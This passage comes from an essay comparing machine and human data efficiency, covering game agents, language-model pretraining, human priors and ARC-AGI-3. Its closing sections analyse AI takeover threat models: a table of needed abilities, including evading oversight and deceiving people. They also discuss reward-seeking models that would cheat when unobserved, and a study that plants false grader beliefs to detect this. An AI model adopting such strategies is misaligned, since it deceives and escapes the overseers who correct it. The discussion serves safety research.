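| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The agent's median score of 1.29, which puts it above the human tester on at least half of the games, is a better summary than its mean of 2.43. Agents can score many times the human total in a few games, which pulls up the mean, so a mean above 2 does not imply that the agent is twice as good as a person at most games. BBF, for example, has a higher mean than the first EfficientZero but a lower median.

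EfficientZero used one five-hundredth of the data that DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent, had used, and came close to the performance DQN reached after about 38 days of play. Five hundred is about nine doublings, and the two papers are under seven years apart, so data efficiency doubled about every nine months. Dorner's 2021 study, which took sample counts from published training curves, estimates a doubling time of 10 to 18 months for Atari and shorter times for some simulated robots. These are the fastest sustained gains in data efficiency measured so far. However, researchers worked on the same few games throughout and could adjust their methods to them.

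### Practising inside a learned model

Several of these agents need less real experience because they learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. The agent first plays the game and records each screen, action and reward. The network then learns to predict the next screen and reward from the current screen and the chosen action. Even when rewards are rare, every recorded step gives the network a whole screen to predict. Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can practise on imagined sequences, and it may take thousands of imagined steps from one real step. In most systems, the agent then returns to the real game, collects new data where its predictions were poor, and repeats the cycle.

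This saving has limits. If the world model wrongly predicts that walking through a wall earns points, the agent will learn to walk into walls. Practice in imagination also can't teach the agent a rule of the game that doesn't appear in the recordings.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, 2025) describes a large-scale example. Its agent, Dreamer 4, was trained to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. They taught the agent to imitate the human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model. The agent did not play the real game until its final test, when it obtained a diamond in about 0.7% of hour-long attempts and an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%.

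Whether this is data-efficient depends on which data we count. Dreamer 4 used no interaction steps and about a hundredth of the video that an earlier OpenAI agent learned from. But its 2,500 hours of video amount to more than a year of full-time play by people who already knew the game. Physical robots are a more practical test, because trial and error is slow and can break the machine. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about an hour, without a simulator.

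### What a saved example costs

World models, ensembles and repeated passes all replace data with computation. DQN updated its network once for every four steps of play, while BBF makes eight updates for every step, 32 times as many, and uses a larger network. The text experiments increase computation even more. A compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens would train a model of about 10 million parameters for one pass. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble has five models with 7 billion parameters in total, each trained for about 16 passes, so it used roughly 10,000 times as much computation on the same text.

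A comparison at equal performance is more useful to a developer who could gather more text. According to Q Labs, eight H100 chips do about 100 times as much computation in an hour as nanochat needs for one pass through the 100 million tokens. At that rate, one pass through 1.2 billion tokens, which gives about the same loss as the April record, would take around one chip-hour, compared with 2,176 for the record. The true ratio is lower if the best nanochat model for 1.2 billion tokens is larger than the one in that comparison. But even if that larger model took ten times as long on each token, the record would still have used over 200 times as much computation to avoid gathering 1.1 billion tokens.

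Some of the progress came from better methods. On Slowrun's one-hour track, the loss fell from 3.402 in February to 3.195 in late April, which raised data efficiency from 3.9-fold to about 6.1-fold, while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. The changes included shuffling the text differently on each pass, averaging the parameters from several points in training, and training the model to predict more than one token ahead. By late April, the 15-minute track had also overtaken the original 47-minute entry. On a log scale, the one-hour track's gain is about two-fifths of the rise from 3.9-fold to 12.1-fold on the unlimited track. More computation therefore accounts for over half of that rise, and methods that work with a nearly fixed amount of computation could account for much of the rest.

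### Whether the gains carry over to large training runs

Slowrun uses less than a hundred-thousandth as much text as a leading model. Q Labs itself says it is an open question what happens at larger scale, and the evidence conflicts.

Kim and colleagues expect the gains to last. For each recipe they fitted the lowest achievable loss to

$$L = E + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}$$

where $D$ is the amount of unique text. If two recipes share the same $E$ and $\alpha$ and differ only in $A$, we can set their losses equal and find that the saving in text is

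$$\frac{D_{\text{old}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

which doesn't depend on the amount of text. The fitted exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and $E$ was between 1.89 and 1.96. That looks like good agreement, but small differences in $E$ become decisive at large scale. Suppose $E$ were really 1.96 for the ensemble recipe and 1.89 for the standard one. The saving would then vanish by about 3 trillion tokens. With the two values swapped, it would be around 100-fold. Experiments that stop at 1.6 billion tokens can't tell us which is closer to the truth.

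*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its fits to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters imply that computation becomes a poorer substitute for data as models grow and text becomes more plentiful. But the study covers repetition and paraphrasing, not the strong weight decay and ensembles that extended the gains.

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, present a formula that includes both overfitting and ensembles:

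$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa} - F\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{\mu} N^{-\nu}\,U^{-\epsilon}\,R^{-\rho}$$

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with $UR$ as the number of tokens seen over $R$ passes. The fourth is the harm from overfitting, which is zero on a single pass and grows with further passes and with the size of the model relative to the text. The last is the benefit of averaging $M$ models, which is zero for one model. When the formula is extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and $10^{29}$ FLOP, its predicted optimum is an ensemble with nearly 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule would give. A compute-optimal Chinchilla run on the same text would take $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the ensemble would use about 13,000 times as much computation. Vegesna and colleagues found that their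 rule for choosing training settings still worked well at 16 times the computation used to fit it, which is encouraging but covers only a small part of the extrapolation.

The best evidence that some of the gain carries over comes from the largest experiments. The four-pass result held for models of nearly 9 billion parameters, and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining helped in runs of up to a trillion tokens. Both gains were moderate, and nobody has published a test of a 10-fold saving at near commercial scale.

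### Why developers left these gains alone

Developers with plenty of fresh text have no reason to train on less of it using hundreds of times more computation. A new token is at least as useful as a repeated one and takes the same computation to process. Running costs also discourage the data-efficient recipes, which favour huge models or ensembles. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers who expect heavy use of a model prefer a smaller one trained on more text. Researchers shared these priorities. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that earlier alternatives to next-word prediction were meant to lower the loss within a single pass over the data, so their value over tens or hundreds of passes went largely untested.

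The slow progress in data efficiency for text may therefore be due more to weak incentives than to technical limits. Weight decay and ensembles are old techniques, and Slowrun's entrants tripled the starting result in two months. Developers' incentives are changing, since computing budgets are growing much faster than the supply of text.

In some sciences data is already the main constraint, because each example may require a laboratory experiment or hours on a supercomputer. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same recipe as q0 to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. The resulting models matched ones trained by existing methods on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. As with Slowrun, part of this gain may come from repetition alone. At 20 million tokens of molecular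 data, a baseline with a well-chosen number of passes over the data had a loss of 0.6095, and the full method lowered it only to 0.5935. In the molecular tests, learning from earlier copies of the model helped most when data was scarcest, while running the same layers repeatedly helped more as the dataset grew. If text behaves the same way, reusing layers is the more promising of the two for large language models.

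## How far machines are from human learning

People seem to learn from far less data than any of these methods need. A young person has heard and read roughly 100 to 200 million words. The lower figure comes from *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages. Dwarkesh Patel reaches the higher one in *The data black hole at the center of AI* by assuming 2,000 words an hour from birth to adulthood. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 135,000 to 270,000 times as much language.

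The gap looks just as large in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 7 million and 330 million hours. Even if we count all of a teenager's 90,000 or so waking hours as preparation, Waymo's total is over 70 times as large and Tesla's about 3,600 times. These totals overstate what the systems needed, because many of the miles came after they could drive, but they also leave out the billions of simulated miles Waymo trains on.

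None of these ratios measures data efficiency, because they compare learners that perform at different levels. A leading model can discuss law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which no person can, and some of its 27 trillion words of training text are needed for that breadth. On narrower skills the gap can be small, as the best BabyLM entries showed for grammar with at most 100 million words. But no model trained on so little text can reason like a 12-year-old or knows as much about the world.

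Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. People start a new task with strong priors, take in far more than words, and have much larger brains than any artificial network. Patel has a reply to each point.

### What people bring to a new game

The best measurement of human priors comes from *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing its rules or layout, and gave each version to 120 new players.

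| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| What the objects were | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces players could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What the objects were, with misleading pictures instead | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces were usable, and which ones were alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
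| What the objects were, and where they were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects and surfaces | 20 | 40 |

Nearly all players went for the key before the door when everything was visible, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the objects. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The true effect is probably larger than the 11-fold rise in time, because many players gave up on that version.

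This explains part of the gap between people and machines. Dubey and colleagues also tried a smaller game, which people finished in about 3,000 key presses. A learning algorithm that started with no prior knowledge took about 4 million. When new textures hid the meaning of the objects and surfaces, people needed 6,500 presses and the algorithm still needed about 4 million, so the gap shrank from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Players still knew many other useful things, such as that things fall and that games have goals, so the 600-fold gap doesn't measure learning ability alone. The algorithm also dates from 2017, and later agents need far less practice.

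Even those newer agents do badly when rewards are rare, which is when priors help most. In the Atari game Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scores about 100 points after its two hours of play, compared with nearly 70,000 for the human tester.

Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and put a princess in plain view. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

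### Why the genome can't hold a trained network

Some human priors come from a lifetime of experience and some from evolution. If evolution has already done most of the training, a child's 100 million words are only the last stage of a much longer process, and a model that starts from random weights has to learn from data what the child inherits.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it is closer to 0.75, because it has about 3 billion letters and each of the four kinds can be stored in two bits. Leading models take up terabytes. Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network, though it could have passed on a good design for the brain, a learning rule and a set of drives.

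A design that takes up very little space can still be worth a lot of data. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, about three months of waking life. In training, the model sees one whole frame and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the model learns to use the visible patches of the later frame to work out what moved. To find an object, the researchers then shift one patch and see which other parts of the predicted picture move with it.

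The model judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, rivalling several specialised systems trained on human labels. It did about as well when trained on 132 hours of video from a single child. Performance fell substantially when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead of unequal ones. Hiding unequal shares takes only a few lines of code, so something comparable would easily fit in a genome.

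An experiment with newborn chicks also found little or no gap in vision. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week with one rotating object, seen from a narrow range of angles. They could then recognise it from 11 new ranges. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) simulated what the chicks had seen and trained image models on it. All the models did at least as well as the chicks. But before testing each model, the researchers trained a small classifier on top of it using labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 ranges, and the chicks had no such help.

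Both results concern early vision. Aw and colleagues leave out named categories and anything that requires memory over many frames. Nobody has found a comparably compact design that lets a model learn language or abstract reasoning efficiently.

### How much the senses add

A child also sees, hears and touches the things that words describe. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after a discount for the overlap between them. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds. He compares the total with 40 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits of information each:

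$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{7} \times 2 \times 10^{8}}{4 \times 10^{13} \times 4} = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{15}}{1.6 \times 10^{14}} = 15$$

By this count the child has received 15 times as much data as a leading model, not 100,000 times less.

Most of those bits are nearly worthless, though, because one moment looks much like the next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, calls the raw rate "meaningless" for this reason. Patel estimates all sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits a token, Knoche's figure equals 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more. Neither has a good way to measure how much of the sensory stream is useful for learning.

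The better evidence comes from people who lack some of this sensory data. Vision probably supplies most of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet blind people reason as well as sighted people, and so do many people who are both deaf and blind. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern is slightly more cautious, writing that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but that their ability to solve unfamiliar problems often remains normal.

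This makes it hard to believe that the volume of sensory data explains human efficiency. Experience beyond words may still matter, since a deafblind child handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens. A small part of the sensory data may provide most of the benefit. If so, models should gain a lot from a modest amount of the right non-verbal data, but so far they haven't. Images didn't help BabyLM's entrants, and Gwern notes that adding other kinds of data hasn't much changed how fast models improve with scale.

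### Brain size

The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The largest models have perhaps 5 to 10 trillion parameters, by outside estimates. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than these models. Larger models need less text to reach the same performance.

Under the Chinchilla law, making models larger doesn't come close to reducing the text they need to human levels. Even an infinitely large model would need only seven or eight times less text than a compute-optimal one. Trained on a person's 200 million words, it would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model trained on less than 2 billion tokens. That compute-optimal model would be tiny, with around 100 million parameters.

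That limit holds only for models trained in the usual way. Gwern makes an openly speculative proposal to train extremely large models on small, varied datasets, with much bigger adjustments at each step, hoping to force them to generalise instead of memorising. The methods that Kim and colleagues tested, which also favour very large models, reduced the data needed only about fivefold, even at the estimated limit.

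Size may matter more for driving, because the network has to fit in the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, so even if this optimistic estimate is right, the machine would have had nearly 900 times as much practice as a teenager.

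Steven Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 20 or 30 hours of driving practice with the data from a fleet of cars. But he points out that no existing algorithm could spend 18 simulated years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He takes this as evidence that a much better algorithm is yet to be found. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, but he expects them to resemble current methods and to need more computation.

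### Learning a skill after general training

A model that has absorbed trillions of words has rich priors of its own, so if the argument from priors is right, it should learn each further skill with about as little training as an educated adult needs. Patel thinks it plainly doesn't. A programmer can learn a new language without a large team of teachers, but AI developers still hire hundreds of experts to teach a trained model one office skill. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't produced a robot that handles complex, open-ended work.

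This is the strongest of Patel's replies, because it compares trained people with trained models. It is still indirect, because developers want a skill to work reliably for millions of users and may buy more than a model needs to learn it. A few hundred experts cost little compared with the size of that market. Nobody has published how well the same models would do with only the handful of examples a person gets.

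### Learning within a prompt

The clearest cases of fast machine learning happen without training. A model can do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, while its parameters stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A leading model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test that compares this ability with human learning. The test consists of original puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the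 games that at least two of them finished. The typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

For each level, a model's score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human player's actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

with a cap just above human level. The human figure is the median among people who completed the level. A model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. Thinking is free, so the score measures data efficiency in environment steps.

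In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes between moves, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Even 62.7% is a large improvement on the best score of six months earlier. With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

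So a trained model can learn some unfamiliar tasks from less experience than people need. This is direct evidence that machines don't always need thousands of examples to learn a new task. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

The comparison does favour the model in one way. The foundation paid players for each game they finished, regardless of how many moves they took, so they had little financial reason to think hard before each move. A model can reason at length before every action, substituting computation for experience as in the experiments with fixed data. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 to pay a person for an attempt.

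Targeted practice may also have helped. The foundation believes that leading models had been trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, since one model used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. Developers could also have generated thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The scored games are private and differ from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such practice but doesn't remove it.

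Smaller models still do very poorly on this test. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on this one, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82%. So being able to read a prompt doesn't automatically make a model a fast learner. The leading models presumably learn faster because they are larger and have had an enormous amount of training, which fits Knoche's view that good priors make later learning easier.

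Recordings of people and models playing the public games also support that view. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud as they played, and compared them with published records of language models. People used analogies in 26% of their successful games, and models in 22% of theirs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model likened a game to peg solitaire. People correctly recognised a rule before seeing it in action 4% of the time, and models 7% to 11% of the time. The human figure may be too low, since people don't voice every thought, but the models clearly started with useful expectations.

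What a model learns in a prompt doesn't last, because its parameters don't change. Someone who learns a game on Monday can build on that on Tuesday, but a model needs its notes or the full record again. This hardly matters for a ten-minute puzzle, but for a job that takes a person months to learn, the notes might become too long or leave out too much. Short games with fixed rules can't test whether that happens.

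### Which comparison would be fair

For language, the known explanations cover only part of the gap. Brain size accounts for less than a factor of ten under the usual scaling law. Repeated text, heavy weight decay and ensembles give roughly another factor of four over a sensible baseline, though some of that gain overlaps with the gain from size. Together, these would still leave a gap of several thousandfold. The rest must come from innate design, the senses, the model's much broader knowledge or a better learning algorithm, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Breadth could explain much of it, since most of a model's text concerns things a given person never learns. The senses probably contribute less than Knoche's bit count suggests.

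Priors explain much more of the gap between people and machines on new tasks. Dubey's players learned at least 11 times more efficiently with their priors than without them, and the best models now need fewer moves than people in some unfamiliar games. But the gap still seems large in driving, robotics and perhaps office work.

A fair way to test learning from scratch would be to train a model on what one child sees and hears, then check whether it can do what that child can do. *Baby Scale* (2026) begins to do this for language by training models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. Words that were easier for these models to predict also tended to be easier for children to learn.

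To judge what AI systems could do in the world, it is fairer to compare an experienced worker with a fully trained model. Researchers would give both the same small set of examples from a job that the developer hadn't prepared the model for, and count how many each needed to reach the same error rate. They would then take the examples away and test both again a month later. ARC-AGI-3 covers only the first half of that test, and only for puzzles.

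## Whether general capability needs efficient learning

A model that needs thousands of times more practice than a person may seem to lack general ability, however well it performs. Another view is that general ability is what a system can do, regardless of how much training it needed. If the first view is right, current methods might stall before models become capable enough to be dangerous.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

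Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and ways of teaching them, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the system has practised. Priors and experience are both measured as amounts of information relevant to the task.

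If a system needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience to reach the same skill, its score halves. Chollet points out that developers with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill, but its score falls towards zero as the data grows. On this view, a model trained on trillions of tokens may be broad because its training covered so many tasks, without being general.

High skill is a good sign of intelligence in people because they have to learn it. Someone who learned to play chess well could use the same learning ability in many other subjects. But a chess program may have reached its level in a way that helps with nothing else.

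Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) counts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but casts doubt on whether the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence and finds that those based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems already pass, while tests of efficient learning risk being so narrow that they measure only a talent for one kind of puzzle. Leading models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 make the second risk more pressing, since they show either efficient learning or the limits of the puzzles.

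The same work by Chollet gives a practical rule that is more useful than the definition for judging risk. Task performance is the right measure if the task is all we want from the system, but a poor one if the system has to handle situations its developers didn't plan for. So we need to know whether a takeover would involve such situations.

### Sharing the cost of training

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel treats data efficiency as one definition of intelligence, yet argues that models can be extremely valuable without it. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, because that person would be old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. Training a model this way can still be worthwhile because the developer can spread the cost across "billions of sessions".

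Suppose it costs $F$ to teach a model a skill and $c$ to run the model each time someone uses that skill. After $n$ uses, the average cost is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

If $F$ is 10 million dollars and $c$ is 20 cents, each use costs 10.20 dollars over a million uses and 21 cents over a billion, so even very wasteful training is affordable if enough people need the skill.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, goes further in a comment on Dwarkesh Patel's essay. He compares the field's interest in data efficiency to the career mistake of working on your weaknesses rather than making the most of your strengths. The human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but he thinks achieving it in machines might take $100 trillion of research, and that models built with existing methods will be transformative anyway.

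This account explains convincingly why developers don't need to wait for efficient learning, but it works best for common tasks. If a task comes up only a few times, $n$ is small and training isn't worth the cost. If it has never come up, there may be nothing to train on. Patel accepts this limit. He thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from the training data, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. So the case that broad training leads to general ability also needs evidence that the ability carries over to problems nobody has solved.

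### Proofs that nobody could copy

Mathematics now provides that evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

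Claude can't have memorised this proof, because mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years without finding one. For the same reason, the problem wasn't a small variation on a textbook exercise. Training that needs a lot of data can therefore produce abilities that go well beyond the worked examples in that data.

The proof is much weaker evidence about how efficiently Claude learns. The model had presumably trained on more mathematics than any person could read in a lifetime. Lean also makes trial and error easy, since a wrong step wastes only computation. The finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. In Chollet's formula, the generalisation difficulty was very high, but so were the priors and experience.

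A person also supplied some of the direction. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematics is also unusual in having both a huge written record and a perfect, automatic check on every step. The result is weak evidence of how well a model would do where feedback is slow or a single mistake is final.

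### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Leading models still get some easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked the models each question several times.

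The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of question variants counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at just over 92% (Rojas 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

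Most of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four correct answers in a row only

$$0.97^4 \approx 89\%$$

of the time. A low error rate is enough to explain a result in the eighties, without any separate problem of inconsistency.

The sample of questions also makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries.

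It shows that very broad training leaves ability uneven. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Perhaps models are bad at visual perception because developers have trained them mostly on text, which would fit the view that ability follows the data. But a poor method of converting images into a form the model can process could have the same effect. The paper doesn't measure learning, because it doesn't count how many examples a model would need to correct a fault.

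So a system can surpass every mathematician at one problem and still miscount mugs. If general ability means having no strange gaps, models don't have it yet. But a system could still be dangerous if its gaps don't affect the abilities it would need to take over.

### What a takeover would demand

Any list of those abilities is partly guesswork, since no takeover has happened. An AI system would probably need several of the ones below but not all, because strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

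| Ability | What training can provide beforehand | What the system would have to learn during the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Vast amounts of code, and attacks that clearly work or fail | The layout of a particular network and how its defenders react |
| Getting money and computing power | Many examples of online business, with results that are easy to check | How banks and cloud companies respond to suspicious activity |
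| Persuading and deceiving people | Huge numbers of conversations, with quick feedback on short ones | What will influence particular people over months |
| Hiding from overseers | Published monitoring methods and practice with automatic graders | Which checks are in use, perhaps with no second chance |
| Developing new technology | Scientific literature and cheap checks on code and calculations | The results of slow physical experiments |
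| Acting in the physical world | Limited robot data, though people could do the work instead | How to handle unfamiliar places and equipment |
| Defeating organised resistance | A few historical cases and unreliable simulations | How governments and the public respond to something unprecedented |

Models' need for large amounts of data offers little protection against the abilities in the first two rows. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to train models to write code, find security flaws and do business online, and they can spread the cost over a vast number of legitimate uses. The abilities in the last row are much harder to practise because there are few past cases to learn from and opponents would change their behaviour once they understood what was happening.

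### Data-hungry, therefore safe?

Another reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay argues that predictions of machine takeover assume models will overtake people as long as they keep "improving". This reader concludes that if the learning process isn't getting better and there is just more of it, such "fantastical outcomes aren't going to happen".

That conclusion follows only if a takeover depends on skills that a model can neither gain in advance nor pick up quickly. Both conditions are doubtful. Training can supply many of the skills in the table's middle column beforehand. Slow learning in training also doesn't imply slow adaptation afterwards, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show for short puzzles.

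An AI system could also make up for slow learning by running many copies. If 10,000 copies each try something ten times, they make 100,000 attempts, more than a person could make in years. The copies would need to share what they learned, through notes or further training. This works well for searching code for flaws on a private computer, but badly for attacking a live target, because the first few failures could alert the defenders.

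A takeover could also happen over many years, as companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Developers would then collect data on rare situations in the normal course of business and train the next models on it. By the time anyone wanted to take back control, the systems might have had plenty of practice running those institutions.

Slow learning would be a much more serious handicap in a sudden takeover attempt against people who fight back. They could disconnect networks, change procedures or shut down data centres, and each change would make some of the system's training less relevant. Occasional errors would also matter more. A plan with 100 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, works about 5% of the time. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the plan's chance of success rises to about 74%. These percentages are only illustrative, since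 counting mugs isn't comparable to carrying out a step in a takeover, and a system can't repair an error that has already exposed it.

Current kinds of models need a lot of data to learn, so it is fair to expect any sudden takeover attempts they make to fail more often. But that is a weak reason to dismiss the danger, especially if control shifts gradually.

### How broad training could shape motives

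Models' need for so much data could even add to the risk. Because they need so much practice, developers use reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, most of which have automatic graders. This may favour *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts accordingly.

A model can be reward-seeking without *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but it might cheat if it thought nobody would check.

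The variety of training tasks could affect which strategies a model learns. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 training updates, split evenly across the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 updates if there are ten kinds, and about one if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task, such as working out what the grader will reward, can benefit from all 1,000 updates either way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks.

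The starting frequency of a behaviour matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, gives the growth in a behaviour's weight with each batch of training as

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is its average reward advantage and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour found in 1% of attempts therefore starts growing a tenth as fast as an equally successful one found in 10%. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler mathematical model, likewise implies that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it dominates.

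That result depends on strong assumptions. In the main example, reward-seeking starts out more successful than task-specific skill and transfers well between tasks, while task-specific skill hardly transfers. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Broad training could strengthen general skills like that instead. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction covers any strategy that works across tasks, so it doesn't by itself imply that training will favor reward-seeking.

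### Evidence from o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to write in the style it was taught the grader prefers, beliefs about the grader are affecting its behaviour. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised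 that as a test.

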